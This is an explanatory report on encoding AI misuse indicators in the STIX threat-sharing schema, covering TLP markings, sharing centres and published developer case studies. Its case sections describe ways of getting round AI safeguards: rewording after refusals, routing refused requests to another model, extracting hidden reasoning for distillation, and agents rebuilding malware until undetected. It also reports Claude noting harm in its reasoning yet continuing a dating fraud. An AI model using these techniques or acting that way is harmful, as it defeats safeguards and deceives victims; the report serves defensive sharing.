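# Sharing AI misuse indicators in a STIX-style schema

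## How STIX and threat-sharing centres work

Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is an open language that security teams use to exchange machine-readable records of cyber threats. Each record is a short text in JSON, a common format made of named fields and their values. The US Department of Homeland Security contributed the original specifications, and the standards consortium OASIS has developed them since. OASIS members approved the current version, STIX 2.1, on 10 June 2021, along with TAXII 2.1, a companion protocol for sending the records between organisations (OASIS, 2021).

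STIX describes activity on computers and networks in terms of files, addresses, accounts and running programs. Companies that serve large AI models now hold a different kind of evidence, about people who use a model to write malware, run a fraud or ask how to build a weapon. Without knowing how STIX handles an ordinary case, it is hard to judge whether it can represent this evidence too.

### One file and one domain

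Suppose a bank's security team finds a strange program on an accountant's laptop. It arrived in an email disguised as an invoice, and it contacts the domain updates.example.com every few minutes for instructions. The team wants to warn other banks.

In STIX the warning is a graph, with objects as the nodes and relationships as the lines between them. The simplest nodes are cyber-observables, which record facts seen on a system or network. STIX 2.1 has eighteen types of them, and the bank needs two. A file object holds the program's name, size and hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents that is the same for identical copies but changes if a single byte does. A domain-name object holds the domain and, if the team knows them, the addresses it leads to. Two banks that record the same domain can compute the same identifier from it, so their graphs connect at that object when someone combines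 them.

Neither object has a standard field for its author or for anyone's confidence in it. The omission is deliberate, as OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) says that cyber-observables document what happened and "do not capture the who, when, or why". To record that it saw the domain fifty times on one Tuesday, the team uses an observed-data object, which refers to the domain and has fields for a time window and a count. This object still holds only raw information, without interpretation.

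When the team creates a malware object, it is making a judgement that the program is malicious. It can list the file as a sample of the malware, and it then adds a "communicates-with" relationship from the malware to the domain. If the team believes it knows who is behind the program, it adds a threat-actor object, which has fields for aliases, goals, motivation and skill, and an "authored-by" relationship from the malware to the actor.

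Each of these relationships is itself an object and can have its own confidence value. The bank may be nearly certain that the program contacts the domain but much less sure that a known criminal group wrote the program. Other firms can also add relationships between objects they did not create, so one team's file can be linked to another team's suspect.

None of this yet helps a second bank to find the program on its own machines. For that the team writes an indicator, an object that holds a detection pattern and tells the recipient what a match suggests:

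```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--5f0c2a9e-6b1d-4c37-9a42-1d8e7b3f6c20",
  "created": "2026-03-02T09:30:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-03-02T09:30:00.000Z",
  "name": "Control domain of the invoice trojan",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'updates.example.com']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z",
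  "confidence": 85,
  "object_marking_refs": [
    "marking-definition--f88d31f6-486f-44da-b317-01333bde0b82"
  ]
}
```

The pattern is the part that a machine acts on. It names a type of cyber-observable, one of its properties and the value to look for. Longer patterns combine several tests. For example, the bank could write a pattern that matches when the file's hash appears and contact with the domain follows within ten minutes. Simple detection tools cannot apply a time window because they do not store earlier events, so OASIS defines three levels of support and requires time windows only at the highest. The pattern can also be a rule in another language, such as YARA or Snort, which security teams already use, if the "pattern_type" field names the language.

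### Facts and analysis

The string updates.example.com now appears twice in the graph. The domain-name object records it as a fact, while the indicator contains the bank's claim that contact with this domain, from this date on, suggests malicious activity. The bank is fairly sure of that claim.

The difference between an observable and an indicator matters when circumstances change. Say the domain belongs to a florist whose website the criminals had hijacked, and the florist cleans it up in April. The observable is still correct, because the bank did see its laptop contact that domain in March. But the indicator is now wrong, and any bank that still uses it will raise false alarms when people visit the florist's website. STIX therefore lets the creator of an indicator give it an end date, issue a new version or revoke it permanently, while cyber-observables have no versions.

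A team may also link an indicator to a whole campaign or a threat actor. OASIS concedes that such an indicator really detects activity that often goes with a campaign, rather than the campaign itself. It keeps these shortcuts because the detail behind them is sometimes unknown or too sensitive to share.

Suppose a second bank loads the indicator and finds three of its own laptops contacting the domain. It can report back with a sighting, an object that points to the indicator and may add how often, where and on what evidence the match occurred. OASIS distinguishes a sighting ("I saw this threat actor") from observed data ("I saw this file"). Almost everything in a sighting is optional, so a bank that would rather not describe its laptops can report only that a match occurred. A sighting can also have a count of zero, which means that somebody looked and found nothing. If the second bank thinks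 the indicator is wrong, it can attach an opinion object and explain why. The first bank learns from sightings and opinions whether its warning was useful, but STIX doesn't require anyone to send them.

### Confidence and permission to share

The confidence value is a whole number from 0 to 100 showing how sure the creator is that the data are correct. Omitting it leaves the confidence unspecified, which is different from zero. Analysts tend to think in words, so OASIS supplies tables for converting between several verbal scales and these numbers, and software that displays those scales must use the tables.

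Converting between scales can mislead. A rating of "High" on the four-step scale is stored as 85. The Admiralty scale, an older grading of how believable a report is, shows any value from 80 to 100 as "Confirmed by other sources". One analyst's strong hunch can therefore appear to another firm as a corroborated finding, even if every program follows the standard.

The last field in the example refers to a marking, here one from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, in version 2.0, draws the lines as follows:

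| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but no public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share the information more widely than its marking allows must ask the source. STIX markings can also apply to single fields, so a source can share an indicator's name widely but limit its pattern to a few people.

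STIX's built-in markings still follow the older version of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), with white, green, amber and red, and the standard forbids anyone from creating other TLP markings. Version 2.0 of the protocol renamed white to clear and added a strict form of amber, as the SANS Internet Storm Center explained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for a way to express the new labels. Piazza's *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0* put forward an add-on that leaves the standard unchanged, and a GitHub reply to the user chadillac points to the finished version.

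A more basic limit is that software can conform to STIX 2.1 without supporting markings. FIRST did not design the labels to set rules for encryption or handling, and it makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand them. An amber label therefore protects information only as far as recipients can be trusted to follow it.

### How the records travel

STIX does not depend on any one means of transport. A team can pack its objects into a bundle and email them, or use TAXII for regular exchange. Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), a server holds collections of records, and authorised clients request them over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. An operator can group collections by circle of trust, for example with one group for all members and another for the few who work on a live case.

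TAXII 2.1, the 2021 version, works by request only, so a bank receives a warning when its software next requests it. OASIS planned a second service, called channels, that would let a producer push records to many recipients at once, but it only reserved the vocabulary and left the service to a later version. TAXII can also carry formats other than STIX, so a community that needed a different format could keep using TAXII.

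### What a sharing centre adds

A TAXII server can check a firm's password, but it can't determine whether the firm will keep an amber record to itself or tell a competitor's customers about the competitor's infected laptops. In many industries, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) decides which firms get access. An ISAC is a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information.

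Threat-sharing centres date from a US presidential directive of May 1998. According to the National Council of ISACs, which coordinates the centres, the federal government then asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own. The first appeared in 1999. The centres are typically non-profit, and the infrastructure's owners and operators establish them. The council says it has 28 member organisations. The model is still spreading, and in July 2026 the council admitted an exchange for American schools.

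A threat-sharing centre's membership can define who a TLP label covers. FIRST defines an organisation as a group with formal membership and common policies, and says it can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. If a centre adopts that reading, its membership list determines who may see a TLP:AMBER+STRICT record. Centres also write the labels into their own rules. For example, the *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, the centre for retail and hospitality firms, requires recipients to get the source's explicit permission before sharing more widely than the label allows. Firms want to know who will read their reports, because reporting an attack usually means admitting that they suffered one.

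The centres employ analysts too. The ISAO Standards Organization's comparison of the centres lists services such as trend analysis, a test environment for examining malware, an online discussion space and a shared repository. In the bank's case, an analyst at the centre might notice that three members have reported the same domain in a week, remove the members' names and put the warning at the top of the day's list. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology sector's centre, IT-ISAC, describes this ranking of threats as one of an ISAC's key roles. These are the centres' own accounts, and they do not show how much members contribute.

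### Attacks on a model and misuse of a model

Talk of "AI threats" tends to run together two situations that produce different evidence and different victims.

In an attack on an AI system, someone interferes with the system against the wishes of the people who run or use it. In prompt injection, for example, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant follows them when it reads the text for its user. In model theft, an intruder copies the numerical weights that make up a trained model.

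Misuse occurs when a user, often with a valid account, asks an AI model for help with something harmful, such as malware, fraudulent letters or a weapon. The model is working and nobody has broken into anything, and the people harmed may never have used the model. A misuse indicator is any shareable sign that a person or group is using a model in this way. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, attack the model's safeguards in order to misuse it. They count as misuse when the person typing wants the harmful answer.

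The STIX "tool" object comes close to describing a misused AI model. It covers legitimate software that threat actors use maliciously, and OASIS gives the network scanner Nmap as an example. IT-ISAC similarly called AI one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal when it argued against a US government proposal for a separate AI-ISAC.

The comparison holds only up to a point. A scanner runs on the attacker's own computer, and its makers learn nothing of how he uses it. Most people reach the strongest AI models through the developer's servers, where every request passes in front of the developer. The developer can therefore see a fraud in preparation before any victim's network shows a trace of it. (An attacker who downloads a model with open weights and runs it at home escapes this view.)

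The developer therefore has evidence that nobody else has, but it is unclear whether the schema can hold it or whether it is worth sharing. The eighteen cyber-observables include user accounts and software, but not prompts or model replies. A JSON field can store any string, so being able to record a prompt does not show that sharing it would help anyone. The hash of the bank's file will match every identical copy on any machine, but a prompt that one developer saw may never recur in the same words, and it may mean little to a company whose model behaves differently. Sharing the prompt could also expose a customer's private conversation or teach the attack to whoever reads it.

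## What a developer sees when its model is misused

A company that serves an AI model sees the requests and replies that pass through its servers. It also keeps the ordinary records of an online business, such as sign-up details, payments and customers' IP addresses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, each publish reports about people they have caught using these models for harm. These reports are the best public guide to the evidence of misuse that developers have.

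Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, but it presents the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone in the year to March 2026. The developer's own view is also incomplete, because some business customers use a service under which it keeps no record of their conversations, and much of any operation takes place on other people's computers.

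Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside partners and open sources as starting points for investigations. Researchers who follow the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian operator running propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform, led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

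### Malware that rebuilt itself

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone.

One of the most capable was an espionage group that the company labels GTG-20006 and connects to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used Claude to register domains, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

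The group's AI agents also checked whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the malware until no product detected it. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the "skills", reusable instruction files that drove these workflows.

A file hash is a poor indicator against a group that repeatedly checks, alters and rebuilds its files, because the next version may appear before other firms have loaded the warning. This cycle lasts longer than any one file, and apart from the group itself, only the model's developer is well placed to observe it.

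Anthropic published the names of the malware families, one operator's online handle and a set of technical indicators. It identified most victims only by type and region, and it did not explain what first drew its attention to the group. An appendix lists skills that the various attackers wrote.

### A dating service with 4,700 invented users

A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people customers talked to on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, and about 2.36 million messages from Claude. The studio also used real workers, roughly one for every three personas, to make video calls and follow customers on social media. Customers paid for further messages with coins bought in the app.

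Hardly any of this was visible in any single conversation. The system prompt, the standing instructions an app gives a model before the user types anything, looked like that of an ordinary role-play app. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but continued anyway.

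Other companies' models handled the remaining tasks. One suggested replies for the human workers and scored faces for attractiveness, and another generated profile pictures. Each developer therefore saw only one part of the fraud, and that part looked harmless. Most of the accounts came through Chinese resellers of model access. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts with general checks for account abuse, which do not depend on anyone recognising the fraud.

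Anthropic published the operation's domains, one network address, a server name, two app package names and ten brand names. It gave Apple and Google the details of the app-store publishers and the tricks for passing store review, and told the other AI developers how the studio had used their models. A security team could have shared every item on the public list in STIX before chatbots existed.

### Fake newsrooms and their paperwork

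Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, leave more text than most other misuse. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. It published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages and attracted little observable interest from real readers.

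The agency always prompted for the same output format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. But the sign of coordination that Anthropic singles out came from the public web, where the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic published a sample of the sites and their X accounts, and a hosting identifier that ties them all to one operator. It offered the full list separately.

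OpenAI tends to publish less information that a machine could use. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and cartoons about electricity prices and tariffs. It paraphrases the prompts and shows screenshots of the resulting posts, but it doesn't give the number of ChatGPT accounts or a list of indicators. Its most revealing material comes from work reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to write or polish. These reports describe how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and stop Facebook from noticing that the accounts were connected.

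Paperwork matters even more in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). A Russian group that had set up a sham research centre in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material with its models (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Local employees wrote much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). A search of the centre's articles for machine-written text would have found little. Yet this was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in category five of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far such campaigns spread.

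OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, in which investigators followed AI-written social media posts to the website of a supposed institute in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the website's text. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work.

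### A grant application

Evidence of misuse is harder to interpret in biology, because a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a weapon can make the same request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, software that screens requests for a particular danger, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could have made it more harmful. Anthropic investigated further because they presented themselves as civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

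Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a channel that kept no record of content. It also had a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. One of its software tests failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude at all. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the other affected developers and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

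The classifier rarely triggered in two other cases, in which researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from building known weapons without blocking research on new compounds that might become medicines. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Whether a request was blocked is therefore weak evidence of the user's intent. In these case studies, Anthropic names the viruses but not the researchers or their institutes.

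### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers do it routinely with their own models. It becomes misuse when a rival violates the owner's terms by secretly collecting the answers at scale, usually through fake accounts.

After a first disclosure in February 2026, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It gave these counts for five of them:

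| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Accounts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

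Although some of the account figures cover shorter periods than the exchange figures, they show why counting requests per account is not enough. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Xiaomi averaged about 13 per account per day, which an ordinary office worker could easily exceed.

The individual requests often look harmless too, since many ask for help with code or reasoning. The laboratories most wanted Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning it does before it answers. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out this reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, so Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. An investigator who saw only one of the two sessions could miss what they were doing.

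Anthropic looks for irregular metadata that links accounts to the same proxy service, a business that relays requests to hide their origin. It then tries to attribute the whole group to one organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. It has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, and it can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity.

The remaining two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax, show the limits of this approach. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. Those people are ordinary users, so the developer sees nothing unusual in their activity. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases only because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations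 from the service's customers.

Google has also faced distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered it in its February edition, and TechInformed reported one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. That figure covers only one cluster, so it doesn't show that Gemini is copied less than Claude.

In its distillation cases Anthropic names the laboratories and includes what it calls a small sample of their techniques.

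### The missing prompts

The security researcher Thomas Roccia read an early Anthropic report in April 2025 and liked it, but found little in it that an analyst could use. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), a blog post that the AI Incident Database reprinted, he wrote that the report had no network addresses, account details or malware code samples, and didn't name the social media accounts in an influence campaign. It also left out the attackers' prompts, which he considered very important. IOCs are indicators of compromise, the usual term for shareable signs of an intrusion, and Roccia later proposed calling the prompt equivalent an Indicator of Prompt Compromise.

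Much of his list is now out of date, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes attackers' network addresses, Telegram group identifiers, domains, malware names and social media accounts. Prompts are still an exception, because Anthropic mostly describes what attackers asked for and OpenAI's June report paraphrases the prompts throughout.

Developers have said almost nothing publicly about why they paraphrase or leave out prompts. OpenAI paraphrases them without explanation, and no developer seems to have answered Roccia in public. Anthropic came closest to stating a policy in the dating-app case, where it said it had limited its list to infrastructure that it judged to be under the operator's control and useful to the community. That explains its choice of domains, but not why it left out the system prompt.

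One laboratory sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A published list of successful prompts would have let it skip this testing.

Privacy is another likely reason, since a prompt may contain a bystander's words. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been passing its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presenting the replies as the work of its Kimi model. Those requests included internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek did much the same, and one relayed conversation exposed the login details of a Russian government database.

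It is also unclear how much the original prompts would help. Roccia didn't have them, so he used AI models to guess what the attackers had typed and wrote detection rules to match the guesses. He acknowledged that this method relied on assumptions. One of his guesses for a recruitment scam is a request to make a job advert sound professional and like native English, which thousands of honest employers must make every week. The real prompts might be more distinctive, though the ones from the dating studio were not.

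Roccia's case is strongest where a program sends the prompt, because software tends to repeat wording that a person would rephrase. Alibaba's extraction pipeline sent its fixed prompt with every request. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to run a script that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time.

Some malware now contacts a model while it runs, too. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that it had found the first such families that year. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes a later example, HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini and compiles it in memory without saving a file. A security team may have no file to hash for that stage. But if the malware's prompt is fixed, every infected machine sends the same words,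 and the team may be able to recover them from the malware itself.

### Seven layers of evidence

A developer's first layer of evidence is account and payment data, which often points to the wrong person. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret strings that let a program use a model and charge the cost to the key's owner. The attacker rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. SecurityBrief US describes a variant from Google's September 2026 tracker, in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. A firm that shared such an account as an indicator could get the victim blocked.

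Network data has a related weakness. STIX handles addresses, domains and connections well, but a match may identify only an intermediary reseller. The operators in these cases connected through VPNs, rented servers or home internet connections, and several could share one route. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and one account in the biology cases was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

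Prompts and uploaded files belong together because operators increasingly keep their instructions in files. Anthropic found influence operations that reused documents of political doctrine almost verbatim across hundreds of sessions. STIX has a file object, but even small differences between copies of a document change its hash. STIX has no prompt object, but dogesec, which publishes work on threat-intelligence data, has modelled one as an extension.

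The order of events within and between sessions can reveal an operation when no single message does. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. Anthropic saw thousands of calls to a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable code, often one right after another. A legitimate security researcher's log might look similar over a single afternoon. The group's work on network appliances produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and in a separate workflow it tried to exploit such appliances at government organisations. This layer is likely to grow, since the November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers moving from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

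Model outputs are the layer that outsiders can sometimes check. Anthropic tied a user to Russian state media by matching Claude's text word for word with a post on Sputnik Africa's X account. Refusals are outputs too. When Claude declined parts of a Malaysian election-manipulation project, the operator negotiated softer wording and kept working towards the same goal. The refusal followed by the rewording is better evidence of intent than either message alone.

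In these cases, developers report when a classifier blocked something but give no scores. A score of 0.9 might mean something different from one company's classifier than from another's, and retraining either classifier could change what its scores mean. Such a score would not belong in STIX's confidence field, which describes the sender's certainty about the record rather than a classifier's rating of a request.

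The real-world effects of misuse include stolen records, fake websites, infected machines and misled readers. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once it goes live, and then relies on public reporting and other companies' data. Operators' own figures are a poor substitute. For example, the Malaysian operator's dashboard showed millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify.

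Anyone can add fields to STIX, so a record could hold almost any of this evidence. In the table, "no home" means that a recipient could not interpret the evidence even if the record had a field for it.

| Layer | Examples from the cases | Place in STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | Disposable email addresses, stolen API keys, virtual payment cards | Native for accounts and email addresses; extension for keys and payments |
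| Network data | Attackers' addresses, proxy servers | Native |
| Prompts and uploaded files | Fixed prompts, doctrine files, work reports | Native for files; extension for prompts |
| Session sequences and tool calls | Rebuilding malware until nothing detects it, replaying reasoning in a new session | Extension |
| Model outputs | Malware code, political posts, refusals | Native for code saved as a file; extension for replies and refusals |
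| Classifier scores | The score behind a blocked grant application | No home |
| Effects in the world | Fake news sites, stolen records, audience reach | Native for malware and websites; extension for reach and losses |

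## Recording a prompt as a STIX object

STIX 2.1 can already store some ordinary language. Its email-message object has fields for the subject and body, because security teams have long collected emails that criminals send. The standard has no equivalent for text that someone sends to an AI model. OASIS approved STIX 2.1 in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) reserves cyber-observables for facts about a network or host. David Greenwood of dogesec concludes that a prompt can be an observable too, although he argues that it fits badly because the same words can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. A prompt is still a distinct piece of text that a company can log and compare. OASIS expected such gaps and promised that future releases would add objects the community considered necessary.

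### Where analysts put prompts now

Greenwood finds that analysts without a prompt object paste the prompt's text into the description or another text field, or turn it directly into an indicator.

Detection software can make little use of a prompt stored in a description, though a person can read it there. STIX patterns compare only the properties of cyber-observables, so no pattern can search the description of a malware object. If two firms paste the same prompt into two descriptions, the shared text doesn't link their graphs.

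Storing a prompt as an indicator always presents it as a sign of something suspicious, even if the firm storing it isn't sure. Say a firm logs a request to polish a job advert and can't tell whether the sender is a scammer. If it stores the prompt as an indicator and later revokes it because the advert was genuine, it also withdraws its only record of the prompt.

The closest fit for a prompt in the standard is the artifact object, which holds raw content of any kind. A firm could save the prompt there as plain text, but the recipient's software would not identify it as text sent to a model.

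### How an extension works

STIX lets anyone add an object type through an extension definition, which is itself a STIX object. To add a prompt object, a firm first writes a schema, a machine-readable list of the object's fields and the values they accept. It normally publishes the schema at a web address. It then creates the extension definition, which gives the extension's name, version and creator and points to the schema. The definition can include a description for human readers, but only the schema is binding.

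The definition must also state what kind of extension it is:

| Extension type | What it adds |
|---|---|
| new-sco | A cyber-observable, such as a prompt |
| new-sdo | An object for analysis, of the same kind as malware or a campaign |
| new-sro | An object that connects other objects |
| property-extension | Fields for an existing object, kept in a separate block |
| toplevel-property-extension | Fields for an existing object, placed among its own |

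OASIS prefers the separate block. Two producers might give top-level fields the same name but different meanings, and the standard has no rule for settling the conflict. If a later version of STIX adopts the name, the STIX definition overrides all others.

Finally, every object of the new type carries the identifier of the extension definition, so that a recipient can find the schema.

These steps are easy to get wrong. The first worked example in the January 2021 text of the standard has an underscore in an extension type where the standard requires a hyphen, and its sample object cites the wrong definition. Greenwood says that many teams skip the schema or the definition, and that separate teams end up with incompatible objects called "prompt", "llm-prompt" and "ai-prompt" for the same thing. dogesec therefore wrote stix2extensions, software that generates both documents from a short description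 in Python.

### Getting an extension approved

Anyone can create an extension without permission. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (March 2025), a draft note rather than a standard, explains how an extension can gain official backing. It classifies extensions by where they are stored, who manages them and the position that the OASIS committee responsible for STIX takes on them.

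An extension can be published in OASIS's Common Object Repository on GitHub or in another public repository, or it can be kept private. OASIS gives short-term needs, experiments and sharing within a trusted group as reasons to keep one private. A few AI developers could therefore exchange prompts in a format they never publish.

To take the official route, a contributor proposes the extension to the committee. If the committee votes for it, the contributor signs a licence agreement and a copy goes into the repository under a new name. Only committee members may edit that copy, but outsiders can send comments to a mailing list. A further ballot can make the extension a candidate for the standard. Its authors then write a working draft for the committee to review. If the draft is accepted, it goes into the next draft of STIX, though it may still be left out of the final version.

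The committee can also vote to recommend an extension that it does not control. A recommendation may suit prompts better, since the people who study them could keep revising the object without waiting for a new edition of STIX. The repository's README lists extensions with the committee's position on each, so a recommended prompt object should appear there. Competing designs might still remain, because the policy allows several extensions for the same concept to be candidates at once.

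### The ai-prompt object

Greenwood's object is an extension of the "new-sco" type, with its schema in dogesec's own GitHub repository. Here it holds a harmless request:

```json
{
  "type": "ai-prompt",
  "id": "ai-prompt--[UUID computed from the value]",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "value": "Rewrite this job advert in professional English.",
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--3557a8d5-4e04-5f87-a7af-d48a1384d3ca": {
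      "extension_type": "new-sco"
    }
  }
}
```

Greenwood added only one field, "value", which holds the text of the prompt. Other STIX objects can supply some of the context. For example, an observed-data object can record that the prompt arrived 300 times in a week, and a relationship can connect it to a user account. But the prompt object can't record whether the text was a user's message or a system prompt, so the standing instructions behind the Chinese dating apps would look the same as a message from one of their customers.

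The object also has no field for what the sender wanted. Greenwood keeps to STIX's division between facts and analysis by putting the suspected intent into an indicator, whose pattern looks for the exact text. Greenwood's example has a confidence of 85 and a label for the type of compromise, and a relationship can link it to a technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks involving AI systems. If the firm with the job advert had used this design, it could revoke its indicator and keep the prompt. (Anyone who copies the example should add the creation and modification times, which the standard requires and Greenwood leaves out.)

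The labels come from Roccia's work on Indicators of Prompt Compromise (IoPCs), which has four categories:

- prompt manipulation
- abusing legitimate functions
- suspicious patterns
- abnormal outputs

Greenwood uses these labels as a fixed vocabulary for intent, but only the first two convey much about it. A jailbreak is prompt manipulation, while a plain request for malware abuses a legitimate function, the model's ability to write code. "Suspicious patterns" describes how a prompt looks to an analyst. "Abnormal outputs" concerns the model's reply, for which the ai-prompt object has no field. One prompt could reasonably fit several labels, and none identifies the harm. A romance scam and a request for help with a pathogen could both count as abuse of legitimate functions, although a recipient would send them to different teams.

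### Same text, same identifier

An ai-prompt object gets its identifier from its content, as the bank's domain did. OASIS recommends this method for all cyber-observables:

1. Take the properties that define the object's identity. For ai-prompt, this is the value alone.
2. Write them in canonical JSON, a strict form in which any two programs produce identical bytes.
3. Hash the result together with a fixed code, the namespace, which is the same for every producer.
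4. Put the name of the object type in front.

dogesec uses the namespace that OASIS set aside for this purpose. Two companies that record the same prompt with its software therefore get the same identifier, and when someone combines their graphs, the two records become one. Both companies' accounts, dates and indicators then connect to a single object. A company that stored the same text as an "llm-prompt" would remain separate, because the type name is part of the identifier.

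Even the smallest change to the text produces an unrelated identifier. If one company's copy of the job-advert request lacks the final full stop, STIX treats it as a different prompt, and the identifiers don't show that the two texts are nearly identical. In a dogesec tutorial, the sample code and sample output accidentally word one request slightly differently, and the two versions would become separate objects. An analyst can connect such a pair with a "derived-from" or "related-to" relationship, but only after noticing the similarity.

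Merging should therefore work best for prompts that software sends, but even then the companies must agree on what to record. If two developers each saved whole requests from a pipeline like Alibaba's, few of their records would match, because only the fixed prompt stays the same. Both would have to extract exactly the same fixed text. They would also have to redact it the same way, because replacing a customer's name with "[NAME]" produces a different identifier from replacing it with a row of crosses.

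Computed identifiers can help protect privacy. STIX allows a record to refer to an object that the recipient does not have, so a developer could share a prompt's identifier without its text. A recipient that had already stored the same prompt would recognise the identifier, while others would learn little. The protection is weak for short or common prompts, since anyone can compute identifiers for a list of guesses and look for a match.

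### PromptIntel and OpenCTI

Roccia also built PromptIntel, a shared database of adversarial prompts. Each record contains the prompt, its author, a severity rating and an IoPC category. It can also include threat actors, malware hashes, the models involved and a NOVA rule, which detects prompts by combining keywords, similarity of meaning and a language model's judgement.

dogesec published a method for converting these records to STIX. By then Greenwood had decided that exact patterns were too brittle for prompts, since any rewording defeats them, and so the indicator in this version carries the NOVA rule instead. The prompt itself is still an ai-prompt object, and each malware hash becomes a file object.

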